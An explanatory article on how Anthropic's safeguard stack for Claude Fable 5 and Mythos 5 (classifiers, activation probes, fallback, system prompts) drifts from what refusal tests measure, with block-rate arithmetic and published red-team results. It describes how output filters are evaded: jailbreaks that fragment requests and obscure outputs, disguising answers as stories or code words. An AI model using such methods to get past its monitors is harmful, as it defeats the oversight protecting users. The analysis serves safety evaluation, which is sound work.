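# Drift between a tested AI model and the safeguards around it in deployment

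## What a refusal test measures and what a user meets

A refusal test checks whether an AI model declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. An evaluator sends the model a fixed set of prompts and counts how many it declines. AI companies publish these counts when they release a model, usually in a long technical report called a system card, and outside researchers run similar tests. Each result describes one version of the model on one date.

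People who use the model in a product reach it through several other layers. The provider checks their account, puts its own instructions in front of their message, runs separate AI systems on the conversation, and sometimes sends the request to a different model. These layers and the model's own training to refuse make up the *safeguard stack*, which is everything that determines whether and how a request gets an answer. The provider can change most of the stack without changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Over time, the deployed system can therefore come to block more or less than the test found, a change called *drift*.

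Anthropic has published enough about its system for a reader to follow a single request through it, though nearly all the published figures are its own measurements. In June 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Versions 5.1 (September) and 5.2 (November) were released the same way.

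### One request, layer by layer

A security analyst might ask Claude to look for a flaw in a compiled program without the source code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the public version is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled binaries, because searching binaries is more commonly an attacker's technique.

An analyst's access depends first on their account. Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and for life sciences, decides what each covers, and gives approved organisations the more permissive Mythos. When version 5.1 came out on 1 September, the cybersecurity program did not yet include Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it did by November. An analyst stopped at this step in September might therefore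 get past it two months later with the same request. Automatic validation checks can also reject input sent through the API, the programming interface for developers.

The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that precedes the user's message. It doesn't block requests itself, but it changes which ones the model declines. Who can change it depends on the *surface*, the product through which the analyst reaches the model. Anthropic writes the system prompt for claude.ai, its web chat. On the API, developers write their own or leave it out.

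The request must then pass the *safety classifiers*, separate and usually smaller AI systems that read requests or outputs and can stop a response. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses two stages. First, a simple detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and flags whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic, along with the probe's verdict, and decides whether to block it. The probe has nothing to read until the model has begun to process the request, so the usual description of an "input classifier" in front of the model is a simplification here. Only Anthropic can change these classifiers.

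The analyst's request probably ends at this point in a *classifier block*, which means that a classifier stops the request or the response, whatever the model would have said. If the analyst's purpose is honest, most people would call this a *false positive*, a harmless request that the stack blocks. Anthropic's system card applies the term only to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic does intend to block binary analysis, even when it is honest, so this block doesn't count as a false positive under that definition, and a lower false positive rate may not help this analyst.

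If the classifiers had let the request through, the model could still have declined in its own text, which is a *model refusal*. The model's disposition to refuse comes from training, so a lasting change to it requires new weights, although a system prompt can make refusals more or less likely from day to day.

Classifiers also check what the model writes, so they can block an answer partway through. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any text received before the block. The stack may then use *fallback*, which means passing the request to another, usually less capable, model to answer. On most surfaces, cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable 5.1 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but API developers have to turn fallback on themselves. Our analyst may well get an answer from a model other than Fable.

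The last layer is review after the model has answered. Anthropic lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among its defences, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days. Such review can affect only later requests, and only if the provider acts on the account or retrains a classifier on what it found.

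### What counts as "refused"

The analyst could therefore encounter several different events that people would ordinarily lump together. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three response types for the API, and fallback adds a case in which the requested model did not answer but the user still got an answer.

| Event | What the API returns | What a script that reads only the answer text would record |
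|---|---|---|
| Classifier block | A successful response (HTTP 200) with the stop reason "refusal"; the text is empty or cut off | An empty or broken answer |
| Validation error | An HTTP 400 error | A technical failure |
| Model refusal | Ordinary text | A refusal |
| Classifier block, then fallback | Ordinary text, with the other model named in the response | An answer |

The stop reason is the field that records why generation ended. A classifier block counts as a success at the network level, so software that checks only for errors will miss the block. In batch jobs, where a developer submits many requests at once, a blocked item is also marked "succeeded".

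Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether model refusals carry the refusal stop reason. In the three-type table, they arrive as standard text without it. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide in Anthropic's developer cookbook, states that classifier blocks and model refusals are distinct and that both "surface as" the refusal stop reason. The main text of Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes the stop reason to safety classifiers, while its quick-reference table describes it as Claude declining to respond. Sample code that Anthropic published for its agent toolkit prints a message that the model declined. Strands Agents, a separate toolkit for building AI agents, defines the same value to mean that a streaming classifier intervened.

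The three-type table is probably right, because a model that writes a polite "no" has finished its answer normally, and Anthropic has a different stop reason, "end_turn", for answers that finish normally. This is still worth checking, because an evaluator who counts stop reasons will miss every model refusal if the table is right, and will mix model refusals with classifier refusals if the cookbook is right. The policy category attached to a refusal doesn't show which source is right, because Anthropic leaves that field empty for any refusal that fits none of its named categories. An evaluator can check directly by sending a request that the model reliably declines in its own words, on a subject well outside what the classifiers cover, and looking at the stop reason.

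The *block rate* avoids some of this trouble. It is the share of requests in a test set that the requested model does not answer, either because the model refuses or because a classifier blocks the request. A request still counts as blocked if another model answers it instead. Companies often publish other measures, such as Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, which says that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests, and it does not refer to a fixed test set that others could rerun.

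A refusal test would miss a safeguard that quietly degrades answers, because it would score each degraded response as an answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic planned such a safeguard in Fable 5 for prompts that seemed aimed at building competing frontier models. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

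### What the published tests cover

The system card for version 5.1 reports tests of at least three different setups. Anthropic measured cybersecurity capability by testing Mythos with the safeguards off. It left Fable out of those results because the classifiers fired so consistently on the test tasks that Fable's scores would have been close to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured how the model handles harmful requests in general by running it without the production classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic and several outside firms also attacked Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on, to measure how well the cybersecurity safeguards resist attack. One of those firms, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and extracted useful information for two, both dual-use.

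The general test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, comes closest to what people mean by a refusal score. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful prompts through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. With the same weights, adding the system prompt cut the share of harmful responses from about 5.3% to about 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

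Both figures were measured with the classifiers off, so they don't describe what a member of the public gets. They also aren't strictly refusal rates, because Anthropic graded whether the response helped with the harm, and Fable 5.1 sometimes declined and then helped. In one case it withheld the injection dose the prompt asked for but gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. A script that searches for refusal phrases would have passed that answer, but Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many like it.

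*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent capability tests of the model, argues that a score measured without the classifiers describes a system the public cannot use, but that testing with them on doesn't solve the problem because the deployed system keeps changing. The same argument applies to refusal tests. Both kinds of score are still useful, but each should be reported with the date of the test and the layers that were running.

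Researchers also use *proxies* for refusal, quantities that stand in for a judgement on each answer. One is the refusal rate on a public benchmark. Another is the extra reasoning that a model spends on a request before it replies, on the theory that it deliberates longer when it is close to declining. A third is the strength of an internal activation that researchers have linked to refusing. All of these look only at the model. Activations exist inside the model, and reading them usually takes direct access to the weights, with no production classifiers around. Reasoning length needs a model that got as far as reasoning, and Anthropic's documented example of an early classifier block shows zero output tokens. A benchmark could take in the classifiers if someone ran it on the live product and counted blocks separately, but the usual version grades text that the model wrote. (Anthropic's cybersecurity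 probe reads activations too. It looks for the subject of the request, though, not for the model's inclination to refuse.)

### What a model identifier fixes

To make a test repeatable, evaluators name the model by its identifier, a string such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" that goes into each API request. The identifier stands for a *model snapshot*, a fixed set of weights. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind an identifier stay the same for as long as the identifier exists, and that any updated version gets a new one. Evaluators can therefore use the identifier to *pin* the weights. Pinning a component means fixing it to a named version so that it cannot change between two tests.

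For some older models, Anthropic also accepts a shorter name, or alias, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", which points to the latest dated snapshot. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, in a copy from October 2025, says that these aliases move when a new snapshot appears, while snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. From the 4.6 generation on, the undated name is itself the snapshot. An undated name may therefore refer to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that can move, depending on the model's generation.

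The guarantee covers only the weights. Anthropic explains on the same page that the infrastructure around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change while the identifier stays the same. A few paragraphs earlier, it states that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier. Both statements can be true only if "configuration" excludes the classifiers, and the page does not define the word. Anthropic also describes the visible effects of infrastructure updates as occasional and minor. That may be fair for the style or quality of answers, but it understates the effect on refusals, because a safety classifier decides whether the user gets the model's answer at all. The guarantee also does not cover the system prompt on claude.ai or the account rules.

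Models with different names can have the same weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share theirs and differ only in their safeguards. An evaluator can tell from the name which weights a model has and roughly how much protection surrounds them, but not which version of that protection is in use. The fields that Anthropic documents for a refusal include a policy category but no classifier version.

### Two directions of drift

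Drift can begin with a change to either the model or its safeguards. A provider can revise the safeguards while the weights stay fixed. For example, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July with a new classifier. A refusal test of the model without its safeguards would have given the same result before and after that change.

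The model can also change while the filters stay the same. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In long conversations without a system prompt or the production safeguards, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, which leaves the same filters more to catch. Anthropic writes that its layered safeguards helped to mitigate such regressions, but doesn't say there by how much. A change of weights can also affect users differently depending on where they use the model. In the general test of harmful requests, the harmless response rate on the API without a system prompt fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai it went from 99.54% to 99.53%, a difference within the margins of error.

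If the filter is a probe that reads the model's activations, a developer would normally have to refit it for each new model, because new weights produce different activations. Only a filter that works on text can stay strictly fixed from one model to the next.

A release can also change the model and its safeguards at the same time. Help Net Security reported that, by Anthropic's own count, there were about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across claude.ai and two other products. That figure compares each model and its safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the classifiers, the new weights, or what people asked.

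## How a change in one layer alters what is blocked

Simple probability can separate the layers that a figure like Anthropic's 55% combines, at least on paper. It shows how much of a change in the classifiers or the weights reaches the user, and when a test will miss that change.

### The block-rate formula

Take a single prompt, x. Let r(x) be the chance that the model refuses it when no classifier interferes, and c(x) the chance that a classifier blocks it. (These are chances because a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.) The user gets the requested model's answer only if neither happens. Suppose the two events are independent given x, so that for this prompt a model refusal makes a classifier block neither more nor less likely. The chance of an answer is then (1 − c(x))(1 − r(x)), and the block rate of a test set is the average over its prompts of

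1 − (1 − c(x))(1 − r(x)).

Now suppose that the provider revises the classifier and leaves everything else alone. The chance of a classifier block moves from c_old to c_new, and r stays where it was. Subtract the old block rate from the new one: the 1s cancel, both remaining terms share the factor (1 − r), and the change in the block rate is the average of

(c_new(x) − c_old(x))(1 − r(x)).

A proxy based only on the model can't detect this change, because it estimates r, and r is the same as before. A more precise proxy would only narrow the margin of error around the same number.

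A classifier change also has no effect on the block rate for prompts that the model always refuses, because the factor (1 − r) is zero for them. This *masking* matters for refusal tests, which often contain many blatant requests. An evaluator could run a set of such requests through the live product the day before and the day after the provider switched a classifier off, and get a block rate of 100% both times. The change would appear only in a record of which layer stopped each request, since some classifier blocks would have become model refusals. Block rates for harmless and borderline prompts are much more sensitive to classifier changes, because the model rarely refuses these prompts and so nearly all of the change shows up in the block rate.

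### Revised safeguards, same weights

Suppose the model refuses 2% of 1,000 harmless biology questions, and the classifier blocks 40% of them before a revision and 6% after it. If every question has the same chance of being refused by the model and the same chance of being blocked by the classifier, the share stopped by at least one layer falls from 1 − 0.60 × 0.98, or 41.2%, to 1 − 0.94 × 0.98, or 7.9%.

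| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 40% | 6% |
| Model refusals, classifiers off | 2% | 2% |
| Block rate | 41.2% | 7.9% |
| Refusal texts on the live product, per 1,000 questions | 12 | 19 |

The last row could mislead an evaluator. On the live product, users see the model's refusals only on questions that the classifier lets through, and the model refused 2% of those both before the revision (600 questions) and after it (940 questions). Someone who counted refusal texts would report that refusals had risen by more than half, in the same week that users gained access to a third of the test set. Refusals should be measured as a share of the questions that got past the classifier.

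The levels in this example are invented, but the size of the cut is realistic. Classifier blocks fall from 40% to 6%, a reduction of 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the same reduction in biology-related fallbacks from the company's own testing of a retrained classifier. The overall block rate falls by less, 81%, because the model's own refusals remain. If the model refused 20% of the questions instead of 2%, the block rate would fall from 52% to 24.8%, a cut of only 52%.

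### When the layers are not independent

The formula needs the layers to be independent only within each prompt. Across a test set, refusals and classifier blocks are usually correlated, since a disguised request tends to get past both layers. The formula still works if the evaluator applies it to each prompt and then averages the results, but not if the evaluator applies it to the layers' overall averages. Suppose that both layers stop all of 500 blunt requests and neither stops any of 500 disguised ones. Each layer's average is 50%, so applying the formula to the averages predicts a block rate of 75%, but the true rate is 50%. The biology example could treat all questions alike because the possible error was small. With rates of 2% and 40%, the initial block rate had to be between 40% and 42%.

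Independence fails within a prompt when the classifier reads something that the model produced. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so a classifier that checks outputs will normally let it pass, and the same classifier may well fire if the model answers. A safer version of the formula avoids the assumption:

r(x) + (1 − r(x)) k(x).

Here k(x) is the chance that a classifier blocks the request when the model does not refuse. For harmful requests, it is the filter's *catch rate*. This version is always exact, and independence is the special case in which k equals c. Both consequences still hold with k in place of c, so a model-only proxy does not detect a revised classifier, and a model that always refuses hides the revision. Unlike c, k can change when the model's weights change.

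A safeguard can depend closely on the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe reads the model's internal activations and a second classifier checks the exchanges that the probe flags. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45, so more than half of the score's weight is on a reading of the guarded model's own activations.

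Layers can also share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier scores on attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Two text-only classifiers ranked these attempts more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did, and adding the probe to a text classifier improved protection more than adding a second text classifier. The comparison did not cover how much the classifiers' blocks overlap with the model's own refusals, which can greatly affect how many harmful requests get through. For example, if a model refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful requests and a classifier would flag 80% of the same 1,000, then 20 get through when refusals and flags are independent. Without independence, the number could be anything from 0 to 100, and it is 100 if the classifier flags only requests that the model would have refused anyway.

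Some classifiers also react to the prompt when they should be judging the response. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests for this with 250 pairs, each attaching the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, two guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe), give nearly the same verdict in both conditions because they use separate templates for prompts and responses. A guard without that separation might block a refusal because of the prompt that came before it. The block rate would stay the same, but an evaluator would credit the guard for stopping a request that the model had already refused.

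### New weights behind an old filter

In the reverse case, the provider replaces the model and keeps the filter. Of 1,000 hypothetical disallowed requests, the old model refuses 900 and answers 100, and the filter catches 80% of those answers. The new model refuses only 700.

| | Old model | New model, same catch rate | New model, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 900 | 700 | 700 |
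| Answers that reach the filter | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Filter catches | 80 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
| Answers that reach the user | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Block rate | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Here the filter masks a change in the model. The model's refusal rate drops by 20 points, but if the filter's catch rate holds, the block rate drops by only four, from 98% to 94%, because the filter catches most of the additional answers. Even so, three times as many answers get through. If the filter also catches a smaller share of the new model's answers, only 60%, six times as many get through. To keep the number that get through at 20, the filter would have to catch 280 of the 300 answers, or about 93%.

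In the middle column, the filter's blocks triple from 80 to 240, although neither the filter nor what users asked for has changed. Someone at the provider who watched only that count might wrongly conclude that misuse had risen.

Anthropic was in roughly this position when it released Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's biological safeguards. Such a release could look more like the middle column or the right-hand one, depending on whether the catch rate holds.

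### Why the catch rate can change with the model

A filter learns from examples, and a new model's writing style can differ from those examples enough to change what the filter catches, even when the content is the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten versions matched those for the originals almost perfectly. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer but flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points made little difference to any of the filters. The figures are rough, since the largest increase is 12 texts out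 of 50, but the experiment holds the content fixed, which comparisons between models can't do.

The length and structure of a text can also affect whether a safeguard blocks it. Reasoning models write out a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer, and a harmful detail can appear in the middle of a trace that ends safely. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation tools on the answers and reasoning traces of several models. For each of the three models in the main comparison, all six tools had lower F1 scores on the traces than on the answers. An F1 score is high only if a tool catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. On Grok-3's output, for example, LlamaGuard-4 scored 44.7 on answers and 29.3 on traces. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that placing harmless Wikipedia documents alongside a user's query pushed guard models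 towards a verdict of "safe", for unsafe queries as well as safe ones. If a new model includes more background in its answers, an output filter might shift in the same way.

A change of language could also alter what is blocked, because a filter trained mostly on English will have had little training on the Swahili or Bengali that a newer model writes fluently.

Capability is probably the hardest of these to deal with, because the filter is usually a much smaller system than the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally did better at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones did not understand the material. These false positives don't measure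 missed harm, but a filter that can't follow advanced chemistry is likely both to flag harmless text and to miss harmful text when a stronger model starts writing at that level.

More capable models may also be better at hiding what they write. Attackers sometimes ask a model to answer in riddles or code words so that a filter that checks only the output won't flag it, but disguising an answer tends to make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that split the request into fragments and obscured the output. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt, such as a riddle, so the loss of accuracy from that kind of disguise may differ. If later models lose less accuracy when they disguise their answers, more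 of the harmful text that reaches a fixed filter will be both useful to the attacker and hard to detect.

### Guard models on different models' outputs

The most direct evidence would come from running one production filter on successive versions of the same company's model. Most published comparisons instead run open guard models on outputs from different developers. These are F1 scores from Li and colleagues for final answers only, out of 100:

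| Guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 53.9 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 29.5 | 29.7 | 56.9 |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 45.3 | 34.9 | 44.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

Three human experts labelled the models' answers, and about half were unsafe. OpenAI's moderation tool scored almost three times as high on Grok-3 as on Claude. LlamaGuard-4 scored about the same on those two and worst on Gemini, so the gaps can't come only from one model's answers being harder for every tool to classify. The models probably also differed in what harmful content they produced, so the way they wrote it probably doesn't explain all of the gaps.

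Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found an even wider spread in an older test of nine guard models on responses from ten language models, reported in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. One version of Aegis-Guard had an F1 score of 31.2 on Llama 2's responses and 89.3 on Zephyr's. This gap probably overstates the difference in catch rate, because F1 also falls when few responses are harmful, and Llama 2 may have refused more often.

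Newer models still show this dependence. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used two AI judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the same clinical answers for unsafe overconfidence. GPT-5.4-nano was stricter by 54 percentage points on answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by less than five on answers from Grok 4.3. These judges were graders of medical advice, and the comparison can't establish which was right, but changing the answering model moved the gap between them by about 50 points.

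An update to the weights can also break filters that read a model's internals, unless the developer refits them. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and then added noise to imitate an update. The classifiers' scores fell from 85% or more to about 50%, no better than guessing. In 72% of the errors, the classifier was still more than 80% confident, so average confidence did little to reveal the failure. The paper equates this noise with a rotation of about one degree, which seems far too small. Under the paper's definition of Gaussian noise, a level of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length, enough to turn it by roughly 30 degrees. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues also acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may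 behave differently. Although the experiment is good evidence that such a classifier can fail while remaining confident, it does little to show that a small update would break it.

Some evidence points the other way. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to spot invented facts and tested each one on text from other models. Across five models, the scores typically stayed within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probed model stayed the same and only the model that wrote the text changed, whereas Sahoo and colleagues disturbed the embeddings themselves. Detecting invented facts is also a different task from detecting harm. Even so, the result shows that a detector can pick up features common to many models' writing, so a new model does not always lower the catch rate.

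Cunningham and colleagues go further and suggest that the guarded model hardly matters. In one comparison, they tested a filter on Claude Opus 4 against another on Claude Sonnet 3.7. They did not expect the difference in models to affect the result substantially, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. This is plausible for jailbreaks, which their testers were looking for, because a successful jailbreak brings r close to zero on any model and leaves only the classifier to block the answer. But the classifier may not catch the same share of both models' answers, and the model still does much of the blocking for ordinary harmful requests, where r is high.

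### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed how its models respond to sensitive requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the prompt's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The older model answered in full when the request was phrased as a neutral engineering problem, but gave a one-line refusal when the same information was requested a little more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the neutral version, pointed to professional standards and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for a supplier.

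The method behind this is *safe completion*. In training, a response's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. The highest reward goes to the most helpful response that stays within the policy. OpenAI also changed the policy's test from whether the prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would give "meaningful facilitation", that is, materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable.

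In OpenAI's own tests, the change made answers safer. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, an AI grader rated GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in much besides safety training. Between two models that differed only in safety training, the gain on dual-use prompts remained, but safety on malicious prompts was about equal, with a small regression on malicious requests about illicit acts. Unsafe answers also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

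These changes in the model's answers may have made unsafe ones harder for an output filter to detect. A short refusal is easy to tell apart from a full set of instructions, but a safe completion can discuss a forbidden subject for several paragraphs and leave out only the dangerous details. It may look much like an answer that includes one of those details. The unsafe answers that remain are milder, so a filter might well catch a smaller share of them, although each miss would do less damage.

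Safe completions also make the refusal rate harder to interpret. Suppose that the model that refuses 700 of 1,000 disallowed requests gives safe completions in 200 of its 300 answers. Only 100 harmful answers reach the filter. If the filter catches 80% of them, 20 get through, the same number as with the old model. If it also blocks a quarter of the safe completions, users lose 50 acceptable answers. The block rate is now 83%, down from 98%, but no more harmful answers reach users than before. An evaluator has to grade the content of the answers to distinguish this case from the one in which 120 harmful answers got out.

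A provider that changes its policy also has to update its filter, and new instructions may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI judges, some of them specialised safety models, definitions of safety that differed from the ones they had learned in training. The judges' verdicts mostly stayed the same. If production filters behave the same way, a filter built under OpenAI's old rule would keep flagging general talk about car theft until someone retrained it. Other developers are also moving away from bare refusals, so they face the same problem. Yuan and colleagues point to a similar preference in the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that include explanations and alternatives.

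### Safeguards set for each model

Anthropic partly addresses the worry about old filters in its documentation on refusals and fallback, where it says it sets safeguards "for each model individually" and for each policy category, based on what the model can do. If that means retraining every classifier on the new model's outputs and measuring the catch rate again before release, Anthropic should notice a drop from 80% to 60%.

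The statement is narrower than that. It explains, in a passage on fallback, why a flagged request goes to a less capable model in some categories and gets no answer in others. It does not mention catch rates or training on each model's outputs. The evidence is firmer for the probes, since Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in the system that guards Sonnet 4.5. For filters that read text, Anthropic can consider each model individually and still decide that the existing filter is adequate, as it did with the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

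Tailoring the filter to each model would protect users better, but it would make releases harder to compare because each new model would change both r and k.

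## Classifier revisions behind unchanged weights

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5 kept the same identifier for the twelve weeks in between and therefore, under Anthropic's guarantee, the same weights. During those weeks Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one, introduced a new cybersecurity classifier and retrained the biology classifier. Users gained much more help with ordinary biology but lost some help with ordinary coding. Almost all the figures for these revisions come from Anthropic.

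### How Anthropic retrains a classifier

Anthropic described the process in August, when it announced the biology revision. Such a classifier starts from written rules for what it should block and what it should allow. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's *constitution*, a word it also uses for a separate document about Claude's values. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then used the revised rules to develop new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends.

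Rewriting the rules doesn't affect users until someone retrains the classifier, which learns from examples that follow the rules. If Anthropic adds an exception for questions about lab results, it needs examples of such questions labelled as allowed. Even then, the retrained classifier may block some questions that the exception covers. An evaluator therefore has to test the classifier to see what it blocks, since published rules show only what the provider intends.

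Anthropic explains in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it trained its cybersecurity classifier on real or realistic examples of harmful exchanges. It altered these to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works through many steps with tools, since these make large-scale abuse possible. Most refusal tests consist of single questions, so they may be a poor guide to how such a classifier behaves on these longer tasks.

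Anthropic also needs to find out where a classifier goes wrong in use. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it keeps business customers' data for 30 days partly to identify and reduce false positives. Another source of information is a monitoring system called self-assessment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, every Claude model since Fable 5 follows its response with a short assessment that users don't see. The assessment can record the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic reports that on Fable 5, self-assessment picks up 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate.

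Self-assessment does not block anything, so switching it on in June would not have changed any block rate. But it gives Anthropic a running record of model refusals across much of its traffic, and outside evaluators have nothing comparable.

### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because some harmful requests look innocent. To catch more of them, a provider can set the classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the *safety margin* and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

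Suppose users send 100,000 requests related to cybersecurity, of which 500 are harmful. The classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the score at which to block.

| | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,500) | Harmful requests caught (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 1,990 (2%) | 475 (95%) |
| Wide margin | 9,950 (10%) | 495 (99%) |
| After retraining | 2,985 (3%) | 495 (99%) |

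Widening the margin blocks 20 more harmful requests and 7,960 more harmless ones, or about 400 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Under the wide margin, the classifier still lets nine out of ten harmless requests through, but harmless requests are so much more common that they make up 95% of all blocks. A provider may still think this worthwhile if missing a single harmful request could lead to great damage.

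The provider can reverse the wide margin by moving the edge back, which returns it to the top row and loses the 20 extra catches. Or it can keep those catches by retraining the classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests more accurately, as in the bottom row. Most users would barely notice the difference, since harmless blocks fall by 70% or more either way. An evaluator needs harmful prompts close to the edge to tell the two changes apart, because harmless prompts alone won't show which one was made.

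Soon after Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. They should allow many low-risk dual uses, but Anthropic acknowledges that it still blocks "a large fraction" of these, and the classifiers' safety margin overlaps considerably with this category. The margin can also extend to benign uses, such as debugging, patching and reading logs, which the classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change in response to feedback, so an evaluator who sorts prompts into these categories should note the date of the list.

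### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

| Date | What changed | Model weights | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers and a hidden limit on help with frontier AI development | New | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions; the hidden limit affects about 0.03% of traffic |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic announces that the hidden limit will become a visible fallback | Same | No figure |
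| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access because of US export controls | Same | No access for any user |
| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | Same | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; flags more harmless coding, no figure |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | Same | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity safeguards | New | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |

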